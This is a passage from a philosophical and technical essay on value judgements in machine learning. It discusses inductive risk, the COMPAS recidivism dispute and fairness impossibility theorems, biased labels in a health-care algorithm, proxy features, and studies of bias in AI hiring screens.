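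Engineers can also account for the costs of errors during training. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, studies *cost-sensitive* training, in which the engineer assigns a cost to each type of error and the computer minimises the total cost rather than the number of mistakes. For example, if one in a hundred patients screened for cancer has it, a model that tells everybody they are healthy is 99% accurate but useless. Engineers therefore assign a much higher cost to a missed cancer than to a false alarm, which usually leads only to further tests. Karaca concludes that engineers have to make social value judgements to choose these costs.

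Even after testing, someone must choose which errors to accept. One model might wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients and miss 40% of cancers, while another wrongly flags 20% and misses 25%. Neither is better on both counts. Karaca treats one part of the process, checking a model's predictions against the recorded labels, as free of social values. The number of correct predictions is a fact, but deciding whether it is good enough for the intended use involves values.

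His argument about training is weaker than it looks, because engineers can often postpone the choice until after training. Multiplying the penalty for a missed default by five, as the lender did, inflates the model's estimates, so a borrower with a true 20% chance of default gets a score of about 56%. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 50%, it refuses exactly those whose true chance is above one in six. It could have refused the same people by training an unweighted model and setting the threshold at one in six. This works only if the model is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. A small model has to be inaccurate for some borrowers, and the weights help determine which ones.

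Choosing which errors are acceptable also requires deciding whose interests count. Karaca tells engineers to consider the "inductive risk profile" of a model's intended users, meaning how much risk of error those users can tolerate. In medical screening, doctors and patients want roughly the same thing. But when a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the applicant bears part of the harm, and when a court detains someone unnecessarily, that person spends the night in jail. An engineer who bases the loss function only on the users' interests may leave out the people who suffer most from one kind of error.

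Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the same reasoning to tools that predict who will reoffend. He argues that designing them requires trade-offs that reflect values, so the tools are value-laden in much the way human decisions are. He adds that some of these trade-offs affect certain groups more than others.

### Report the probability and let others decide

Richard Jeffrey denied Rudner's first premise, proposing that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to others. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both need to know whether the batch is free of active virus. A 1% chance of contamination might be tolerable for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist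 reports the 1% chance instead, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences.

Rudner had anticipated this response. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability is a kind of acceptance, because a person can be 99% confident of something without first concluding anything about her confidence. Jeffrey seems right, and Johnson allows that a computer may come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey had in mind.

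The modern version of Jeffrey's proposal is to train a calibrated score and let officials set the threshold. A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the people who get a score of 30% should go on to have the outcome. The score is calibrated within groups if this holds separately for, say, Black and white defendants. Calibration is an epistemic standard, and officials can use the same score for different purposes. A judge could use a high score to refuse bail, while a social worker could use it to offer help with housing.

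Many systems do not output a probability for anyone to weigh. Johnson compares two programs that recognise human shapes. One switches on the lights in an office, where 75% accuracy would be annoying but acceptable. The other stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, and has to be nearly perfect. The car cannot pass its estimate to an official and wait, so somebody must decide in advance how probable a pedestrian has to be before it brakes. The complete system contains this judgement, although Jeffrey's defender can rightly answer that the engineer who built the recogniser need not be the one who makes it. Giving the decision to someone else may be a good way to organise the work.

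Even when an official makes the decision, someone has to put the estimate into a form the official can use. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion, partly for this reason. If a tool reports "low", "medium" and "high", its designers have already chosen two cutoffs. A judge who sees "high" may not know whether it means a 40% risk or an 80% risk. Judges may also defer to the tool, and Johnson cites evidence that risk scores do influence their rulings. Biddle examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence.

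A more serious difficulty is that the probability depends on choices engineers made before there was any score, about which records to trust, what counts as the outcome and over what period. Calibration alone does not determine a given person's score either. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants reoffend. A tool that gives everybody a score of 30% is calibrated. If 20 of the 40 youngest reoffend and 10 of the other 60 do, a tool that gives the young 50% and everybody else 17% is calibrated too. A court that detains anyone who scores above 40% would detain nobody with the first tool and all 40 young people with the second. An engineer has an epistemic reason to prefer the second tool because it is more informative, but a third tool, based on employment, might be equally informative and pick out different people.

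Philosophers have had much the same argument about climate models. Eric Winsberg holds that modellers' earlier choices, each with its own balance of risks, affect the probabilities they later report. Wendy Parker replied in 2014 that this exaggerates the influence of social values on those estimates. Her caution also applies to machine learning, since a choice can affect a probability without requiring a moral reason. But where the evidence leaves several options open and the engineer can foresee whom each will harm, she still has to make some of the value judgements that Jeffrey's division of labour was meant to leave to others.

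### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known dispute about errors in machine learning concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that Northpointe (now Equivant) developed for American courts. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software scores their risk from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, which called the software biased against Black people.

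ProPublica's methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains how the reporters reached this conclusion. They obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75% of the matches. They counted someone as reoffending if that person was arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, and compared predictions with outcomes for 7,214 people. The results for the two largest groups were as follows.

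| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

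Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. These gaps depend partly on which scores ProPublica counted as predictions of reoffending. When its reporters counted only high scores, the ratio of Black to white false positive rates rose from about two to about three.

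ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar prior crimes and the same record of reoffending. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than the error rates, because ProPublica did not control for the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also uses.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test, because a judge needs to know whether a given score means the same risk whoever receives it. The last row of the table largely supports the company, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had one. The labels therefore slightly understated Black defendants' chances of a new arrest relative to white defendants', which is the opposite of ProPublica's complaint.

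COMPAS did not meet Northpointe's standard when men and women were compared. About 61% of the men it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who interpreted the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the two standards conflict

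Both sides had the arithmetic roughly right, and mathematical results published later in 2016 explained how that was possible. Four quantities describe a tool that flags some members of a group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool misses.
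- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correctly flagged person, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

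Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups, so in each group 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it misses 40% of reoffenders. The base rate of reoffending is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% in the second. If each group has 1,000 people, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend in the first group and 80 of the 800 who don't in the second.

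The designer could lower the higher rate to 10% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 85% of the reoffenders in that group and still only 40% in the other. No design can make all three measures equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) develops this argument using the Broward County data. It points out that a tool free of predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it. The table shows that most of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. If white defendants had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 23%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

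Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem, also in 2016, that applies to the scores themselves and needs no threshold. Let *x* be the average score of people in a group who do not reoffend, and *y* the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group must equal the base rate:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

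If *x* and *y* must each be the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both groups only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. The tool would then have to predict perfectly, which no realistic tool does. For example, suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and reoffenders in both groups have an average score (*y*) of 60%. People who do not reoffend then have an average score (*x*) of 40% in the first group and 10% in the second.

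The theorem matters for Jeffrey's reply because the conflict remains even if a judge sets the threshold. A designer who reports honest, calibrated probabilities will, on average, give harmless members of the higher-rate group higher scores than harmless members of the other group. This does not refute Jeffrey, because someone whose job is to report probabilities has an epistemic reason, independent of fairness, to choose calibration over equal averages. But that reason does not show that calibration is the fairest standard for deciding whom to lock up.

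This conflict arises whether a human or an algorithm makes the prediction, as Skeem and Lowenkamp stress in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, a study of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. A judge who relies on experience is subject to the same mathematical constraints, although nobody may have counted the judge's errors.

### Are equal error rates the right aim?

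Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who work on the statistics of fairness, think equal error rates are the wrong goal. If a score measures risk accurately, they argue, a court should normally apply the same threshold to everyone. Equalising false positive rates would usually require different thresholds for different groups, so the court would release some people from one group while detaining less dangerous people from another.

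They also argue that a false positive rate is a poor guide to how a court treats people, because it depends on people who were never close to the threshold. In the example above, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in one group who do not reoffend. Suppose the police begin arresting members of this group for trivial offences, and 500 more harmless people come before the court, which releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, but the court still detains the same people as before, and the group is worse off.

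This is a strong objection to using error rates as a target, but a weaker one to using them as a warning, since a large gap between groups is a reason to look for its cause. Corbett-Davies and Goel do not treat calibration as sufficient either. A lender that wanted to refuse a minority could ignore applicants' incomes and score them only by neighbourhood. The scores might be perfectly calibrated, even though the lender had ignored the information that would have helped creditworthy people in poor areas.

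One reply to the case for a single threshold uses the same formula. The best threshold is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the harms of a false positive and a false negative, so it is the same for everyone only if the relative harm of the two errors is the same for everyone. Johnson cites Clinton Castro's observation that being Black already brings disproportionate harm in the American criminal justice system. Suppose wrongful release does the same harm in both groups, and wrongful detention does as much harm as wrongful release for white defendants but 1.5 times as much for Black defendants. The threshold should then be 50% for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. On this view, people who ask for fewer false positives among Black defendants are making the argument from inductive risk, which requires stronger evidence where a mistake does more harm.

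Race, however, is a crude measure of how much detention harms someone. A single parent who would lose her job may suffer more than a person of another race with savings and no dependants. A court could ask about these circumstances directly. Explicit racial thresholds would also face serious constitutional objections in the United States. Still, the reply is right that a single threshold is not neutral by default, because it rests on a claim about harms that somebody ought to defend.

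Another reply considers the person who would not have reoffended. If she belongs to the group with the higher base rate, she is four times as likely in the example to be detained needlessly as someone like her in the other group, and the flag's equal reliability in both groups is little comfort to her. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer that nobody knows in advance who she is, so the court must use the information it has, and it treats everyone with the same estimated risk the same way. The disagreement is about whether fairness concerns how a court reasons or who bears its mistakes, and better prediction would not settle it unless the prediction were perfect. A court can make the disagreement matter less by making a flag less harmful. If a high score led to a text message about the next hearing and help with transport instead of detention, unequal false positive rates would be much easier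 to accept.

The case for a single threshold also assumes that the score measures the right thing. COMPAS scores are supposed to predict crime, but ProPublica and Northpointe both tested them against arrests. Some people commit crimes and never get caught, and others are arrested for things they did not do. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the gap between crime and arrest will differ between groups. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests will then be higher, on average, for the group that police watch more closely, and a single threshold will treat people with the same risk of reoffending differently. Northpointe's main defence cannot rule this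 out, because it relies on the same arrest data.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. ProPublica quotes a Canadian team that studied a rival tool in 2013 and found that ethnic minorities scored higher, more consistently in the United States than in Canada. The team suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, statisticians whose work Johnson discusses, thought the problem serious enough to build a tool whose predictions have the same distribution for Black and white defendants, whatever the arrest records show. Johnson doubts that this would work as a general rule, because women commit fewer crimes than men and equal distributions for the two sexes would probably be a mistake.

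A court could instead predict only violent crime, where police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. But violent offences are much rarer, and rare outcomes are hard to predict. Of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% were arrested for one within two years.

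## Choosing what the model predicts

Courts train risk tools on arrests because nobody has a record of every crime. Similarly, an employer wants people who will do good work, but its files contain supervisors' ratings. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but its files contain diagnoses, visits and bills. Databases don't record danger, merit or need directly, so someone has to choose a label to stand in for each.

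### Measuring something that nobody records

Social scientists call a property like need or "teacher quality" a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the construct its users have in mind. Jacobs and Wallach applied the idea to fairness in computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. For instance, a patient's medical bills might be a good measure of how much work she makes for a hospital but a poor measure of how ill she is.

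*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) lists Jacobs and Wallach's seven components of construct validity. Suppose a hospital uses patients' bills to measure need. The bills have *face validity* if they look like a plausible measure, and *content validity* if they cover every relevant aspect of need, including suffering that no treatment relieves. They have *convergent validity* if they agree with other measures of need, such as blood tests, and *discriminant validity* if they do not also reflect something else, such as how close people live to a clinic. They have *predictive validity* if they predict related outcomes, such as emergency visits, and *hypothesis validity* if they support what doctors already know, for example that need tends to rise with age. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when the hospital uses the measure, and assessing that requires some view of which consequences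 are good.

Companies do not usually choose labels by working through such a list. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. It examines *problem formulation*, the work of turning a broad goal into a prediction task with a definite label. The people involved always negotiated the formulation and rarely had explicit moral considerations in mind when they settled it. A study of one team cannot show how common this is, but it does show how a label could become fixed without anyone treating it as a moral choice.

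Even a small change of label can matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing taxpayers to audit. The researchers found that predicting whether someone's misreported tax exceeds some limit, rather than predicting the amount, greatly changed who the algorithm selected. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing an extra $2,000 and another has a 10% chance of owing an extra $50,000. With a limit of $1,000, the first taxpayer ranks far higher under the yes-or-no label, but the second ranks higher under the dollar label because their expected debt is $5,000, compared with $1,600 for the first.

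### A programme for patients with complex needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of label choice. It concerns a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating that benefit would mean working out how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need. By industry estimates, they apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

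Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

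The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice was reasonable in several ways, since insurers record spending accurately, sicker people tend to cost more, and the programme existed partly to save money. It was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

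At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients. To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

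A simpler audit could have missed all this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the selected group, so they looked over-represented. Their average costs were also higher than white patients' ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were considerably sicker. The problem appears only when someone compares the health of patients with the same score, using a measure other than cost.

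### How poor access becomes low predicted need

The algorithm was trained to predict cost, and its scores were well calibrated to cost for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The disparity must therefore have come from the relation between cost and health.

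Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Insurance does not remove every barrier to care, since people also need transport and time off from work or childcare. Some of the gap may come from how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. In one trial the study cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

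In *Nature* in 2020, Kusner and Loftus recommended diagramming the causes in such problems. Need and access to care both affect cost, and ethnicity can affect access. A model without data on access can easily treat the effects of access as differences in need.

To see how this happens without race as a feature, suppose groups A and B each contain 100 patients with three chronic conditions, 100 with four and 100 with five. Patients in group B get a quarter less care than equally ill patients in group A, and each patient's spending stays the same from year to year.

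| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost per patient, group A | Yearly cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

The computer learns to predict next year's cost from last year's. Its predictions are exactly right for all 600 patients, and it has no information about who belongs to which group. Yet a patient from group B with a score of $6,000 has four conditions, while a patient from group A with the same score has three. If the hospital has 200 places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, it admits everyone in group A with four or five conditions and nobody from group B. The 100 people in group B with five conditions are passed over for 100 healthier people with four. If the label were the number of conditions, the places would go to the 200 patients with five conditions, half of them from each group.

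More data or a better learning method would not help, since the cost predictions are already perfect, but removing information might. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case to study how the choice of features matters when the label is biased. If the model in the example used only the number of conditions, and not last year's spending, it would predict the average cost of $8,750 for everyone with five conditions and $7,000 for everyone with four. These predictions would be wrong for every patient, but the 200 places would go to the sickest people.

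### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three new models the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and checked the results on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

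| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models were about equally good at finding expensive or sick patients, but the Black share of the group almost doubled between the first and the last. The 26.7% is a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a new label could achieve at this hospital, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

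Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of score would have made it 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

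### Was it just a mistake?

One could object that the manufacturer merely corrected a measurement error. It wanted to measure need, found that its measure was poor and changed it. An engineer with a faulty thermometer would do much the same, and nobody would conclude that measuring temperature is value-laden. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves describe label biases as fixable, and their fix needed no new statistical technique.

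The objection is right that once a hospital has decided the score should track illness, whether cost does so equally well for Black and white patients is a factual question, and the evidence clearly shows that it doesn't. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, and that it fails because it is not "an ethically adequate stand-in for need". This seems to underrate ordinary validity checks. Cost would pass as a measure of how much care people use, but as a measure of need it fails a test of convergent validity, which compares it with chronic illness in each group. Someone does have to think of splitting the data by race first, because cost and illness are closely related in the population as a whole.

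The thermometer comparison fails at an earlier point, because everyone agrees that a thermometer should measure temperature, while people can reasonably disagree about what the care-management score should measure. Accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, since each of the three models in the table is the best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict. An insurer that wants to control its budget could correctly call the cost model the most accurate. A hospital can call the chronic-conditions model better only if it believes that extra care should go to the sickest patients rather than the most expensive ones.

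Having decided that, it would still have to define sickness. Simply counting a patient's conditions gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and treats two mild illnesses as worse than one severe one. Doctors can estimate how much pain, disability and risk of death each condition brings, but to combine these into one number, someone must judge how much each matters. The manufacturer's new index raises a similar question about how to weigh health against cost. The sickest patients also may not be the ones whom a nurse and extra appointments would help most, so deciding whether to prioritise need or benefit is a choice about how to ration care.

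Choosing a label for a contested purpose requires non-epistemic values, even if the later engineering does not. This does not imply that every label is political. For a machine that sorts mail, the digit a careful reader sees on the envelope is very nearly what the post office wants to know. Nor does it imply that the manufacturer had bad motives, and the evidence suggests the company did not notice the problem. A defender of the value-free ideal could also accept all of this and follow Parker's proposal, with the hospital setting the aim on moral grounds and the engineers finding the label that serves it best. That would be sensible, but it requires the hospital to know that there is a choice. In this case the stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and the manufacturer had already chosen cost as the label.

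The better label, a count of recorded conditions, may also be incomplete. A patient who rarely sees a doctor can have an undiagnosed illness, so the count will tend to understate need in the same people whose bills understate it. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the study measured.

### Checking labels since 2019

Later researchers have tried to catch bad labels before anyone builds a model on them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tests a method called AEquity on the health-cost problem. The researchers took a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, and labelled it in three ways: by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that AEquity can identify the least biased of these outcomes even from a sample this small. A developer could therefore run the check early and with little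 data, but only on labels that someone has already collected.

Medical institutions have put much of their effort into a different problem, the use of race as an input. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race this way. That change may help elsewhere, but it would not have affected the care-management algorithm, which never used race.

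American regulation has a similar gap. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies nondiscrimination law to AI in patient care. Hospitals and insurers must take steps to assess whether their algorithms use information related to race, sex, age or disability, as Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reported. An assessor who checked only whether race was a feature would have passed the algorithm. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS confirmed in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force.

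Other federal protections have weakened. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The old regulations covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains. The discrimination caused by a badly chosen label is typically unintentional.

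Hospitals will also have less information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, certified health-record software has had to give its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including its intended use, the data it learned from and how its developer validated it. From 28 December, the HTI-5 rule, which the government finalised in October 2026, removes that requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the dispute. Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. That reply is persuasive for label choice, because a doctor treating a patient can't easily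 discover that a score for need was based on bills.

*Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) reports that Britain's NHS Race and Health Observatory called in September 2026 for racial equity to be part of all AI in the health service. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) recommends that American hospitals conduct an equity audit before purchase, and it provides sample contract clauses that require transparency from vendors. To catch a problem like the one in the care-management algorithm, a hospital would need to ask the vendor which recorded outcome the score predicts, then use another measure of health to check whether patients with equal scores are equally sick.

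## Why removing group labels does not remove group differences

The developer of the care-management algorithm left out patients' race, and many employers delete names and photographs from applications before screening them. Both remove information about group membership to prevent a model from treating groups differently, but other features often supply it. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another, as a postcode can indicate race.

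### How ordinary features reveal a group

A feature is a proxy for sex if knowing it changes the probability that an applicant is a woman. Suppose half of an employer's applicants are women, and 6% of the women and 2% of the men have a psychology degree. An applicant with that degree is three times as likely to be a woman as a man, a probability of 75%. If features are unrelated to one another within each sex, each additional one multiplies the odds again.

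Suppose also that the employer's managers underrated women. They gave good reviews to 60% of men and 40% of women who did equally good work, and none of the features in the table below affects how well anyone works. The employer deletes sex from its records and trains a model to predict reviews. If *w* is the probability that someone with an applicant's features is a woman, the most accurate prediction is

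chance of a good review = 0.4 × *w* + 0.6 × (1 − *w*)

The last two columns show what happens as an applicant's features accumulate from the top row down.

| Feature | Share of women | Share of men | Probability of being a woman | Predicted chance of a good review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology degree | 6% | 2% | 75% | 45% |
| Volunteers at a school | 12% | 4% | 90% | 42% |
| Practises yoga | 20% | 8% | 96% | 41% |
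| Has worked part-time | 40% | 20% | 98% | 40% |

Without any features, the model would predict 50%. A woman with all four features gets 40%, the same score as if the model had used her sex directly. The weights that best predict the reviews already lower the score for each feature, so the model does not have to estimate anyone's sex as a separate step. A man with the same four features also gets 40%, although the managers would have given him a 60% chance.

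Most earlier audits of hiring by language models varied the applicant's name, which an employer can delete. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the information that remains. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write one résumé for each. They then made versions of each résumé with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. This gave 4,100 résumés, with the same qualifications in every version for a given job. The table shows how well Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified gender as the researchers restored each kind of information. An F1 score of 1 is perfect, and guessing between two equally common genders gives about 0.5.

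| Information on the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| Qualifications only | 0.47 |
| Languages added | 0.47 |
| Activities added | 0.77 |
| Volunteering added | 0.86 |
| Hobbies added | 0.98 |

Languages alone raised the score for ethnicity from 0.13 to about 0.97. Thirty-two volunteers did about as well as the models once they could see all the information.

The researchers also had 18 models choose between each of these résumés and a version without the extra information. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, and Indian applicants did worst. On average across the models, the most successful group's win rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. Requiring the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce this gap, which rose slightly on average to 7.2 points.

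Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so their figures measure how models respond to strong cues, and real hiring may involve weaker ones. Some details could also matter for the job, since a robotics club may indicate technical interest. The researchers doubt that job relevance explains all the differences, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When they varied only the applicants' languages, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested, though no job description required a particular language. The language test is less convincing, because Mandarin could help with customers in a country where three quarters of people are Chinese.

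### Useful proxies and empty ones

An employer could not delete every proxy without losing useful information, because most facts about people's lives correlate with some group. Suppose a warehouse tests whether applicants can lift 25 kilograms. More men than women pass, so the result is a proxy for sex, but it also shows which applicants of either sex can do the job. By contrast, practising yoga, in the example above, predicts reviews only because more women than men do it.

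Looking within each group distinguishes these cases. In the example, 40% of women and 60% of men get good reviews, whether or not they practise yoga. When the employer combines the sexes, 46% of people who practise yoga get good reviews, compared with 51% of the others. This apparent effect of yoga comes entirely from the higher proportion of women among those who practise it.

To make this comparison, the employer needs to know who is a woman. If the employer includes sex as a feature during training, the model can attribute the difference in reviews to sex, and the weight on yoga falls to zero. The employer can then score every applicant with the same value for sex, and everyone in the example gets 50%. Deleting sex before training rules out this correction, so a model trained without data on sex can disadvantage women more than one trained with it.

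Checking whether a feature predicts the label within a single group does not show that the feature is useful if the label is unfair to people who have that feature. If managers mistreat returning parents, for example, a career break would predict poor reviews even among women alone, so it would look like a useful feature. Many features also mix information about ability with information about group membership. A career break might slightly affect someone's skills and also indicate that she is a mother.

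Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of the problem. According to a Reuters investigation published in October 2018, the company began building it in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The tool learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the program neutral towards those terms but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not measure how much the tool disadvantaged women.

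### Screening applicants with games

Far better evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large. The company provided the data under an agreement that did not let it veto the findings.

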